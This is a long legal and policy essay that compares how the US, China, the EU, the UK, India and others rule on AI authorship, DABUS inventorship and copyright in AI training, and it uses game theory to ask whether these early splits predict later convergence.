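# What early national splits over AI authorship, liability and labelling predict about global coordination on AI

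## What would it mean for AI rules to converge, and why might early splits predict it?

Since about 2023, courts and legislatures have been deciding who, if anyone, is the author of a machine-generated picture, whether AI companies may copy other people's works to train their models, who pays when an AI system does harm, and whether AI-made content must carry a label. Their answers differ between countries. If the rules grow more alike, companies can sell one product everywhere and governments gain some practice at agreeing about AI. If they drift apart, agreement on harder matters, such as the safety of the most advanced systems, may look less likely too.

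Two rulings from 2023 illustrate the disagreement. On 18 August, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal court in Washington, D.C., upheld the US Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture that an AI system had generated. On 27 November, in *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court held that a user of Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, owned the copyright in an image made with it. But the facts differed, as Whitney notes in *Court Says No Human Author, No Copyright*. The American applicant had told the Office that the work lacked traditional human authorship, while the Beijing plaintiff relied on a series of chosen prompts and settings.

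In *Who Owns AI-Generated Creativity?*, Yu reads the differences among the United States, the EU and China as a sign of possible "global regulatory fragmentation", but also points out that none of the three recognises AI as an author. Both observations are fair. Which deserves more emphasis depends on what convergence means and how much an early disagreement can predict. A split exists where two or more jurisdictions (countries, states or unions with their own courts and laws) have answered the same legal question differently on similar facts. The 2023 pair only partly meets this definition.

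### Which rules bind whom

A statute binds everyone under the legislature's jurisdiction, including courts, until the legislature repeals it or a higher law overrides it. A court ruling binds the parties, and whether it binds anyone else depends on the court's rank and the legal system. In the US, a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, but an appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts beneath it. China has no general doctrine of binding precedent, and the Beijing court also wrote that AI images require "case-by-case assessment".

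An agency decision applies a statute to one matter, such as a request to register a copyright. The decision is final for the applicant unless a court overturns it, and the court's review may be fairly narrow. Skadden's *District Court Affirms Human Authorship Requirement* (2023) reports that the judge in *Thaler* held that the Copyright Office had not acted arbitrarily or capriciously or otherwise violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make decisions. A technical standard, such as a published specification for marking a file as AI-made, binds nobody until a law or a contract refers to it.

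Courts can also leave a question undecided. The US Supreme Court turned down Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, which left the refusal in place. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) explains that the Court can still take up the human authorship requirement (the rule that copyright exists only where a human made the creative choices) in a later case.

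These differences in force can make rules look more alike than they are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compared provisions on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in twenty jurisdictions that host no leading developer. It concludes that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied, which were risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

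### Why two opposite answers can both stand

Copyright is territorial, so a country's copyright law governs only acts done within its borders. *International Protection*, from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), calls this a well-established principle. Treaties connect the national systems without merging them. According to WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention*, that 1886 treaty requires each member to give works from other members the same protection it gives its own nationals' works, a duty lawyers call national treatment. Protection in one country also does not depend on protection in the work's country of origin.

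So a Chinese user who seeks protection for an AI image in the United States gets whatever protection an American would get there, which may be none, and an American in China gets the protection Chinese law offers. Neither country breaches national treatment. The convention sets some minimum standards, such as a general term of fifty years after the author's death, but it does not define "author". A World Trade Organization agreement extends most of the convention's rules to WTO members that have not joined it.

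Copyright's territoriality has exceptions. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fifth Circuit Interprets Copyright Termination and Renewal Provisions to Apply Worldwide*, a US appeals court held in January 2026 that a songwriter who had signed away a copyright in 1963 could use a US statute to recover it worldwide. The court suggested that the usual presumption against applying US law abroad has less force for ownership than for infringement, and it saw no conflict with national treatment. Still, countries can generally disagree over copyright for decades without having to resolve the split.

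### What convergence is

Political scientists Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, define policy convergence as the growing similarity of policies over time, and they measure it by a fall in the spread between countries. This is separate from whether rules are getting stricter. Suppose three jurisdictions score 2, 5 and 8 on a ten-point scale of strictness. If they move to 4, 7 and 10, all of them have tightened their rules, but the gaps between them are the same. If they move to 4, 5 and 6, they have converged, though their average score is unchanged.

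A few countries can also converge on rules very different from everyone else's, and a bloc might form this way. A bloc is a group of jurisdictions whose rules agree with each other and differ from those of other groups across many questions, so two countries that share a rule on authorship but disagree about liability and labelling are not a bloc.

All this concerns convergence in law, where written rules or court doctrines become more alike. Convergence in practice happens when companies behave alike across jurisdictions even though the written rules differ. For example, a company might put the same label on every AI image it produces because one large market requires it. How often companies will do this is in dispute. Schwab and colleagues review an argument that compliance with AI rules is divisible, meaning that a company can keep one trained model and vary only the documentation, giving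 European customers the full version and others a thin one. They also report the reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, so separate versions would cost too much. The outcome will depend largely on whether a given rule applies to the model or only to the documents around it.

Neither kind of convergence requires coordination, in the sense of governments deliberately adjusting their rules to one another's. Holzinger and Knill list treaty obligations as one cause of convergence among several. Governments also adjust under competitive pressure, copy a model from abroad, give in to a stronger state or a lender, or independently respond to the same problem in the same way. Two countries with identical rules may never have discussed them, in which case the similarity would be poor evidence that they could negotiate a treaty.

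### Three structures of interaction

What an early split implies depends on what each side gains by matching the other. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that scholars too readily treated every problem of international cooperation as a prisoners' dilemma, and that coordination problems have quite different properties. Game theorists use "coordination" for any situation where players do better by matching, whether or not they talk. The numbers in the tables below are illustrative. Each cell gives country A's payoff, then country B's, and higher is better.

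In a pure coordination problem, any choice works as long as everyone makes the same one. For example, two countries might want AI labels that each other's software can read, without caring which format they use.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format 1** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format 2** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An early split here is an accident of timing. Both sides lose from it and neither has a reason to defend it, so it should disappear once they notice, unless switching is expensive. If it still lasts for years, the most likely explanation is that the two sides never had much to gain from matching rules.

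Agreeing gets harder when each side wants its own format to become the common one, perhaps because its companies already use it. Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes".

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's format** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's format** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Both would still rather match than not, but a split is now a starting position in bargaining, and it can last a long time because holding out may win better terms. Suppose A can concede today and get 1 a year, or hold out for a year at 0 and then get 3 a year if it wins and 1 if it loses. If the arrangement will last two years in all, including the year of holding out, then holding out is better on average only when A's chance of winning is above one half. If it will last eleven years, a chance above one in twenty is enough. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*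 (Fearon 1998) uses a fuller model to show that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the harder they bargain over its terms, and the later they may sign. Once they settle, neither gains by leaving.

In a prisoners' dilemma each side gains by being laxer than the other, whatever the other does.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

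Suppose A starts strict and B starts lax. A gets 0 and can get 1 by loosening its rules, so the two converge on lax rules, and both are worse off than if both had been strict. Convergence can therefore be a sign that cooperation failed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes something close to this among the AI powers, where talk of an arms race leads each government to put off concrete constraints at home while professing support for "responsible AI". Repetition can help, since a country that expects to deal with the other for years can deter it from being lax by loosening its own rules in response. If A stays strict for years while B stays lax, then A probably values strictness for its own sake, and the payoffs in the table are wrong.

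*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic scenarios about AI risk, sorts AI problems along the same lines. It treats standard-setting as a coordination problem, whether or not states prefer different standards, and races to build more capable systems as a prisoners' dilemma. This sorting is a useful start, but Fearon gives two reasons for caution. First, most of the work is in deciding what the states want, which the theory doesn't explain how to do. Second, real negotiations usually involve both problems, because states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then worry about cheating on it. When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, cheating is easier to deter, but the bargaining is harder to finish.

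Because laws are territorial, a country sometimes loses almost nothing when another country answers differently. None of the tables covers this case, because there is hardly a game between the countries. A split can then persist because they are indifferent to it.

### When a split is evidence

All of these situations can produce an early split, so a split alone does little to identify which situation the countries are in. It is easier to tell from whether the split then fades quickly, hardens into a dispute over whose rule wins, or closes because the stricter side gives way.

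The same caution applies to prediction from past cases, because a split is evidence against convergence only if splits are more common in fields of law that stayed apart than in fields that came together. In an invented example, eight of ten fields that eventually converged had early splits, as did nine of ten that never converged. Someone who began at even odds and then learned of an early split should lower their estimate of the chance of convergence from 50 percent to 8 in 17, or about 47 percent. Reclassifying a single field could erase that small change. If only two of the converging fields had begun with a split, the estimate would fall to 2 in 11, or about 18 percent.

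With the original numbers, the absence of an early split would be more informative than a split. Two fields that converged and one that did not had no early split, so seeing none would raise the chance of convergence to about 67 percent. Courts meet a new technology at different times and under different statutes, so early disagreement is probably common whether or not rules later converge, and real history may therefore resemble the original numbers.

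Court rulings have a further weakness as evidence, which is that most disputes never produce one. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), set out how the model works. Each dispute sits on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct departed from the legal standard. Both sides know where the standard lies, but each misjudges somewhat where their own case falls. They go to trial only if

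*P*<sub>p</sub> − *P*<sub>d</sub> > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *P*<sub>p</sub> and *P*<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff wins, *C* is the two sides' total cost of a trial, *S* their total cost of settling, and *J* the sum at stake. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard, which means a 50 percent chance, and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, which means 16 percent. The gap is 34 points and a trial is likely. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations below the standard, and the defendant one further still, both think the plaintiff will almost certainly lose. The gap shrinks to about 2 points, and they settle. Close calls go to trial and clear cases do not.

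The central claim of Priest and Klein's theory has held up well. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed medical malpractice files and found that 10 percent of the claims involving a real error went to trial, compared with 23 percent of the claims without one. Other parts of the theory have held up less well. Plaintiffs do not generally win half of all trials, although Priest and Klein predicted that they would under certain conditions. Contrary to the theory, win rates also allow some inferences about the law in many plausible settings, so rulings provide some evidence even though they are skewed.

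This skew probably makes disagreement over AI law look larger than it is. Early judgments cluster where the law is unclear. Judges in Washington and Beijing might well agree on the easy cases, but those cases produce no judgments to compare. The settlement model fits Thaler's suit badly because his opponent was a government office, but the suit was still a selected case, since it concerned a picture with no claimed human author, the starkest form of the authorship question. This particular filter doesn't apply to statutes, because a legislature can act without waiting for two parties who fail to settle.

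Settlement rates also vary by country. Klerman and Lee put the rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often at 20 percent or lower elsewhere. American judgments therefore leave out more of the ordinary disputes than judgments from countries where few parties settle, and part of an apparent difference in doctrine may come from which cases reached a judge.

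## Do countries disagree about who is the author of AI-made work?

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is a series of patent applications by Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist behind *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. In 2018 he began applying for patents on a flashing light designed to attract attention and a drinks container with a fractal surface. He said that DABUS, an AI system he owns, had invented both. The applications named DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the owner, on the theory that whoever owns a thing also owns what it produces. He eventually filed in eighteen jurisdictions, so the inventions, the applicant and the central claim stayed the same while the law varied.

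### One applicant and eighteen patent authorities

The outcomes in the table come from WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Inventorship (Update of SCP/37/5)* (2026) and the Artificial Inventor Project's *Patent*, a tracker that Thaler's side maintains. The two differ on India and Singapore, where the table uses WIPO's account because it is newer.

| Jurisdiction | Outcome | Date |
|---|---|---|
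| South Africa | Office granted a patent naming DABUS, without substantive examination | July 2021 |
| Australia | Trial judge accepted DABUS; full court reversed; High Court declined a further appeal | 2021; April 2022; 2022 |
| Switzerland | Court rejected DABUS but accepted Thaler as inventor | June 2025 |
| Germany | Top civil court rejected DABUS but set a low bar for naming a human | June 2024 |
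| United States | Appeals court rejected DABUS; Supreme Court declined the case | 2022; April 2023 |
| United Kingdom | Supreme Court rejected DABUS; High Court later rejected Thaler as inventor | December 2023; 2025 |
| European Patent Office | Appeal board rejected DABUS, and later Thaler's attempts to name himself | December 2021; February 2026 |
| Japan | Supreme Court dismissed the last appeal | March 2026 |
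| Israel | District court upheld the refusal | December 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Office refused | January 2024 |
| Taiwan | Refused, with no further appeal | By March 2026 |
| Canada | Patent commissioner refused; appeal pending | June 2025 |
| China | Office upheld its refusal; court challenge pending | January 2024 |
| India | Office refused; appeal pending | April 2026 |
| New Zealand | High Court upheld the refusal; further appeal allowed | March 2023 |
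| South Korea | Seoul High Court upheld the refusal; appeal pending | May 2024 |
| Brazil | Office's lawyers advised that an AI cannot be an inventor; refusal under appeal | August 2022 |
| Singapore | Application abandoned without a ruling | September 2023 |

The DABUS patent applications, which named an AI system as the inventor, failed in sixteen of the eighteen jurisdictions. South Africa granted a patent, but it is a weaker exception than it looks because its patent office does not examine applications in substance. The Artificial Inventor Project replies that the office does check formalities, including the naming of an inventor. That is true, but a formalities check gives little idea of what a South African court would decide. Managing IP's *DABUS* also pointed out at the time that someone could still oppose the registration.

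Australia is the only country where a court accepted that an AI can be an inventor. The trial judge reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whatever performs an action, so it can refer to a thing as well as a person, and that nothing in the Patents Act ruled this out. The full court overturned the decision less than a year later, bringing Australia into line with the other countries that had ruled. It held that a patent rewards human endeavour and that the whole scheme of entitlement starts from a human mind.

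The law firm Brooks Kushman (2026) says courts and patent offices have largely agreed that an inventor must be human, though for different reasons. American judges relied on the word "individual" in the statute. Germany, India and the European Patent Office put more emphasis on legal capacity, since an inventor acquires a right and can pass it on, and a machine can do neither. A Seoul court added that nobody had shown that an AI could act without algorithms or data from humans. The sixteen refusals are not independent tests, however, because patent laws nearly everywhere assume an inventor who can sign a form and assign a right. The Indian office also found that the application lacked an inventive step, so it would have failed even with a human named as the inventor.

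Authorities disagree about whether anyone is the inventor if DABUS is not. Thaler again tested the question, this time by naming himself. The Swiss Federal Administrative Court accepted him as the inventor in June 2025, ruling that it was enough that he had trained and used DABUS, recognised that its output was a patentable invention and submitted it. The British office refused, saying it had clear evidence that Thaler had never believed himself to be the inventor, and the High Court upheld the refusal in 2025. The European Patent Office found his papers contradictory because they named him as the inventor while stating that DABUS had conceived the invention.

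So the Swiss office is now examining an application in Thaler's name, while in Britain he has neither a patent nor a pending application. This is partly because of what he wrote on the forms, but the legal tests also differ. In the United States an inventor must have conceived the invention, whereas Germany's top civil court requires only a human contribution that substantially influenced the overall result. The legal scholar Daria Kim, whose commentary WIPO summarises, complains that the German court never asked whether the person named had really invented anything. Under such a loose test, almost any AI-made invention has a human inventor, so the rule that inventors must be human excludes very little.

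### The same picture in Washington and New Delhi

Thaler has tried the same approach in copyright. In November 2018 he asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, with the machine as sole author. The Office, a trial judge and, in 2025, an appeals court all turned him down. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, explains that Judge Patricia Millett relied on the Copyright Act of 1976 and did not address the constitutional arguments. Millett also stressed that the human authorship requirement is easy to meet, because the author must be a person but can be the person who "created, operated, or used artificial intelligence".

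The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 and gave no reasons. Its refusal did not make Millett's ruling national law or settle anything about pictures that people make with AI. The government had wanted to keep the case narrow, and in their *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition*, Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026) presented it as a dispute over an image with no human author. Crouch (2026), in *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case*, called this a strategic reframing that kept the harder questions about human-AI collaboration open.

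India's Copyright Office has ruled on the same picture. Thyagarajan reports in *AI-generated work can get copyright but AI system cannot be author* (August 2026) that Registrar Unnat Pandit refused to enter DABUS as the author because it is neither a natural nor a juristic person. This matches the US position. But under Indian law, the author of a computer-generated work is "the person who causes the work to be created", and Pandit found that this person was Thaler because he had designed the system, chosen how to train it and supplied its inputs. Thaler maintained that the machine had worked without a text prompt or human intervention, but Pandit wrote that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work."

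The Indian office refused the application only after Thaler declined to change the author's name. Had he entered his own, he might well have obtained a registration. The US Copyright Office treats purely AI-generated material as outside copyright, whoever is named on the form. Although both offices refused, they therefore disagree more than Washington and Beijing did in 2023, and in this case both considered the same picture.

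### China since *Li v. Liu*

Most people who make pictures with AI write prompts, and Chinese courts have repeatedly ruled on their claims. In *Li v. Liu*, the plaintiff used Stable Diffusion in February 2023 to make a picture of a woman in springtime. According to Ambartsumian and Cannon's *Why the Obsession with Human Creativity?*, he wrote prompts for what he wanted and "negative" prompts for what he did not, such as bad hands and missing fingers, and adjusted the program's settings. He then added prompts and changed the settings until he had the final image. Within a week, the defendant had posted it on social media beside her poetry, without its watermark.

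The Beijing Internet Court considered whether the picture reflected the plaintiff's intellectual effort. According to China Justice Observer's *Landmark Ruling* (2024), the court found that he had made aesthetic choices and used personal judgment from first conception to final selection, and held that the picture was his original work. Chinese authorities later listed the judgment as a "typical case" for other courts to consult.

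The People's Court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, reached a similar result in the "half heart" case. According to the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the plaintiff generated an image and altered it with editing software, and two businesses then used it without permission. The court ordered both to pay compensation.

Claimants began to lose in March 2025, when a court in Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, ruled against a designer over three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. She had made them in Midjourney, another image generator, from a single short prompt, and had posted them online with the prompt to attract manufacturers. Licensing talks failed, and the defendant companies used her prompt to generate similar designs, which they modified and sold as chairs. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, reports that the designer could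 not produce the same pictures again from nearly the same words. The court took this as a sign that the pictures looked the way they did by chance. It asked for records showing that the user had made distinctive choices and changed the initial output, but she could not provide sufficient records. A higher court in Suzhou dismissed her appeal.

The Beijing Internet Court announced a comparable ruling on 16 September 2025, about an image of a crystal cat pendant. The claimant had kept no records of making the image and tried to recreate it during the lawsuit. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* explains that this failed because he had only used the software to describe the finished image, which did not show his original instructions. Judge Wang Yanjie said that generating an image takes much less intellectual effort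 than painting one, so courts must look closely at each case, and advised creators to keep detailed records. In November, a court in Shanghai's Huangpu district held that prompts amounting to an unstructured list are only ideas, which copyright does not cover.

Commentators disagree about whether Chinese courts have changed their standard. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *China Trends and Developments*, describe a shift from accepting basic human selection and direction to requiring proof of substantive creative control. Technology's Legal Edge, writing after the Zhangjiagang case, argued that the courts had applied one principle throughout and reached different results because the facts differed. Claimants have won two cases and lost three, but that record doesn't show which reading is right, because at least two of the losing claims were plainly weaker than Li's successful claim. One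 rested on a single prompt, and the other had no supporting records. The courts do seem to expect better evidence than before, but a claimant with a series of prompts and settings like Li's, and the records to prove it, might well win today.

### What counts as control in the United States

The nearest American counterpart to these rulings is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It has less legal force than a judgment, but the Office applies the same views when it decides what to register. The Office holds that authors do not lose copyright by using AI as a tool. They keep the rights in their own work where it remains visible in the output, and copyright can also cover creative editing and arrangement of AI material. Prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result to make them its authors. The Office bases this conclusion about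 prompts on how generally available systems work now, so its answer could change with the technology even if the statute did not.

The US Copyright Office bases its general conclusion about prompting mainly on the fact that the same prompt can produce many different pictures. The Zhangjiagang court in China relied on the same fact when it denied copyright to a designer's pictures of butterfly chairs, but it treated the unpredictability as evidence about those pictures, not about prompting in general.

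The Office has registered hundreds of works with AI-made parts. Applicants must disclose more than a trivial amount of AI material and describe what they contributed themselves. A comic book, for example, can have copyright in its text and the arrangement of its panels but not in the individual AI-made pictures.

Jason Allen is challenging the Office's view of prompts in a federal court in Colorado. He used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture that won an award at a state fair, and he compares the software to a camera. The comparison has legal support, because in 1884 the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright in a posed portrait of Oscar Wilde despite the objection that a machine had made it. The Office responded in January 2026 by requesting judgment itself. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* summarises the Office's argument as a claim that Allen wants credit for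 expression that Midjourney created. The docket showed no decision by mid-2026. A win for Allen would bring American law close to *Li v. Liu*, while a loss would give the Office's view the backing of a court, though only a trial court.

### Rulings in Europe, Japan and South Korea

On 11 October 2023, about six weeks before the Beijing ruling in *Li v. Liu*, the Municipal Court in Prague applied a similar test. It held that a person could in theory own the copyright in an image they had prompted, if the image was the unique result of their creative activity. The claimant failed to show this and lost. DLA Piper's *Can AI-generated content be protected by copyright?* (2026) also describes a Munich ruling of 13 February 2026 about AI-made logos. The Munich court accepted that human intervention could create copyright in an AI's output, but not where the user gives general, open-ended instructions,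 however many, and leaves the creative decisions to the system.

These are low-ranking courts, and the EU's top court has yet to rule on who owns an AI-generated picture. But its general standard, that a work must be the author's own intellectual creation, suggests the same answer. In a December 2024 questionnaire, EU member states generally said that AI-generated content qualifies for copyright only if the human input was significant.

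Japan's highest court has settled the patent question, but no Japanese court seems to have decided who owns the copyright in an AI image. The best available guidance was issued in May 2024 by a subdivision of a government advisory council. According to Ambartsumian and Cannon, its factors include the number and detail of the instructions, the number of attempts and the choice among several outputs. They think someone claiming copyright would have the best chance in China or Japan. South Korea's judgments on DABUS also concern patents, so they offer little guidance on copyright for a person who uses an image generator as a tool.

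### Laws that need no human author

A few legislatures decided who owns computer-made work before modern image generators existed. Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates without a human author. It gives copyright, lasting fifty years from creation, to the person who makes the "arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The minister responsible called it the first copyright legislation anywhere to deal specifically with artificial intelligence. Lawmakers also had weather maps and statistical data in mind.

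Applying the rule to a generated picture raises two problems. First, it is unclear who made the arrangements. The UK government thinks it will usually be the person who typed the prompt, but in 2006 a court held that a computer game's designer, not its players, had made the arrangements for the images on the screen. By analogy, the copyright might belong to the AI developer. Second, section 9(3) applies only to original works. British courts have since defined an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, with a "personal touch", which is hard to find in a work that by definition has no human author. The government expects judges to find some meaning for the rule, since Parliament clearly intended it to have an effect, but no court has decided what it means for generative AI.

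In March 2026 the government proposed to remove this protection unless evidence emerges that it is useful. Its main reason was that almost nobody seems to use section 9(3). It also noted that the United States and China attract more AI investment without such a rule, but it was not trying to match them. Fewer than half of the respondents to its consultation answered the questions about the rule, and 78 percent of the online respondents who did opposed keeping it. Few AI companies defended it. OpenAI said that repeal would not affect it, because it claims no copyright in what its systems produce. If Parliament agrees, British law will move closer to American law without any negotiation between the two countries.

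Even then, some difference would remain, because British copyright in sound recordings and films rewards the producer's investment and does not require creativity. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and so would an AI-generated song.

Several other jurisdictions have rules like section 9(3), though some commentary treats it as unique. The UK government names India, New Zealand, Hong Kong and Singapore. Its list leaves out Ireland, whose Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 also treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author of a computer-generated work. Because Ireland is bound by the EU's standard of originality, the tension in British law exists there too.

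Since 2023, Ukraine has had a special right, separate from copyright, for non-original output that a computer program generates without a person's creative contribution. The right lasts twenty-five years and belongs to those who own or license the program. Because it does not require originality, it avoids the British contradiction.

### One image in four jurisdictions

Suppose a designer writes forty prompts, keeps a record of them all, and then repaints the figure in the foreground by hand. The table lists predictions of how the rules of four jurisdictions would apply to this case. Only some of the predictions rest on a court ruling.

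| | Copyright in the image after prompt 40? | Copyright in the repainted figure? |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | No, on the Copyright Office's present view | Yes, if the repainting is creative |
| **China** | Probably, if the prompts show specific choices | Yes, if the repainting is creative |
| **Germany** | Perhaps, if the designer and not the system made the creative decisions | Yes, if the repainting is creative |
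| **United Kingdom** | Probably, while section 9(3) lasts; afterwards only if the prompts express the designer's own creative choices | Yes, if the repainting is creative |

A shop that prints the whole picture on a T-shirt has probably infringed the designer's copyright in all four places. If it crops out the figure and prints only the background, the designer has no claim in the United States, in the Office's view. The designer has a good claim in China and an uncertain one in Germany.

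The records also matter in different ways in each country. In China, the whole case may depend on them. They would also help in Germany, because they show whether the prompts were detailed or vague. In the United States, they help separate what the designer painted from what the machine generated, but if prompting does not make anyone an author, a record of forty prompts is no more useful than a record of one.

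### How much of the 2023 split is left

There is a good case that the split of 2023 has shrunk to a difference over how much human input is enough. Almost every authority that has considered the question refuses to name a machine as author or inventor, and both China and the United States deny copyright to output with little human input but allow it where people have shaped the result. Technology's Legal Edge described the Zhangjiagang ruling as a possible step towards convergence between the two countries. Later rulings support that view, though almost all the movement has come from China.

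The disagreement between countries has narrowed less than it seems, because the facts of *Thaler* and *Li* were so different that comparing the two cases overstated the original gap. In autumn 2023, courts in Beijing and Prague applied nearly the same test and reached different results because the Beijing claimant had better evidence.

The reading also leaves out a disagreement over which kind of human input counts. The US Copyright Office requires a person to control the expression in the finished work. The Indian registrar counted the labour of designing and training the machine, although Thaler said that nobody had directed the picture itself, and the Swiss court gave similar weight to training in the patent case. No amount of work on the machine would satisfy the American test for the picture, so India and the United States disagree about more than how much input is needed. That split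 became visible only in August 2026, and Britain's proposed repeal would leave fewer countries on India's side.

China and the United States now seem to differ in degree, with prompting as the main exception. A Chinese court can find authorship in a series of prompts, while the US Copyright Office has ruled this out for current technology. An image made the way Li made his would probably still get copyright in China but not in the United States.

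### Why the remaining difference matters for software

Guadamuz (2026), in *AI has no copyright?*, argues that the dispute over authorship will matter most for software, not pictures. Google reports that AI generates 75 percent of its new code, up from 25 percent in 2024. Greg Brockman puts OpenAI's figure at about 80 percent, and one estimate for new code in general is around half. Software is one of the world's most profitable industries, and its companies rely on copyright when they license and value their products. If writing prompts never makes someone an author, a growing share of their code has no copyright.

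Guadamuz doubts that the law is so harsh. He points out that the popular belief that AI output has no copyright rests on a handful of American decisions. Programmers also select, test, rewrite and arrange what an AI gives them, and even the US Copyright Office accepts creative modification and arrangement as authorship. So a program may have a thin layer of copyright over a large amount of material that anyone can use. DLA Piper warns of "copyright contraction", in which a company's rights shrink as AI does more of the work, and suggests relying on trade secrets, confidentiality and contracts instead.

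Those substitutes work much better for code that never leaves a company's servers than for software that anyone can download. Open-source licences let people use code on certain conditions, which are backed by the threat of a copyright claim. Suppose an AI agent writes a module from a short instruction, and a rival copies it and ignores the licence. In the United States, the original company might have no copyright to enforce. In the UK, it could still try to rely on section 9(3). In China, its chances would depend on whether the instruction and later changes showed enough creative effort, and whether anyone had kept records of them. All of these results are uncertain because courts have so far ruled mostly on pictures and logos.

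This difference matters more as AI agents write more software. Developers now give them tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and a single instruction can produce thousands of lines of code. With less human input per line, the United States, China, India and Britain will disagree about the authorship of more programs, even if none of them changes its rules.

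## May AI companies copy protected works, and who answers for copied output?

People arguing over whether AI companies may "copy" works can mean at least five different acts. For example, a company may download a newspaper article into a collection. It then makes further copies during training, when software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make it better at predicting the text. The finished model may have memorised the article, so that it can reproduce the wording without looking it up. A chatbot may also fetch the article live from the newspaper's website when a user asks about the news. Finally, the chatbot's answer may repeat the article's wording.

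Verfassungsblog (2025) treats training, the model itself and the output as separate copyright problems. A court can allow some of these and forbid others. Most rulings so far have decided only one or two of them, so two rulings that seem to conflict may concern different problems.

### Fair use and training in the United States

The US Copyright Act has no specific rule on AI training. Companies rely on fair use, a general defence that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Under the first factor, a use is "transformative" if it gives the material a new purpose or character. Because courts apply the factors after the copying has happened, a company training a model cannot be sure that its copying is lawful.

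Two federal judges in northern California ruled on generative AI two days apart in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. Judge William Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use, in a summary quoted in *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025). The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books, and Alsup noted that they would have had a different case if it had.

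In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued over the training of Meta's Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta. He warned in the opinion, reproduced in Midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, that training generative models on protected works without permission will be illegal "in many circumstances". Meta won because of gaps in the authors' evidence. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) quotes Chhabria's remark that the ruling shows only that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments" and failed to build a record for the right one.

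Chhabria thought the right argument was market dilution, meaning that a model can produce so many competing books that sales of the originals fall, even if no new book copies a line from them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he called this indirect substitution "highly relevant" but found that the plaintiffs had not pleaded it sufficiently. He also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training data would harm the public interest. Alsup had already dismissed the dilution argument, which, according to Mass Law Blog, he compared to a complaint about teaching "schoolchildren to write well". Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because one person with a language model can mass-produce commercial text.

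The first appellate ruling on AI training went against the AI company. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, sued the start-up Ross Intelligence in 2020. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross's contractors used thousands of these to write about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and several passages from judgments. Ross then trained its search engine on the memos. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

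Ross's search engine showed users only passages from judgments, which nobody owns, and never the headnotes. But the court looked at the purpose of the whole product. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so the court found Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its training questions from some ten million free judgments, but used the headnotes because they were easier. It also hoped that customers would drop Westlaw for its own service, and some law firms did.

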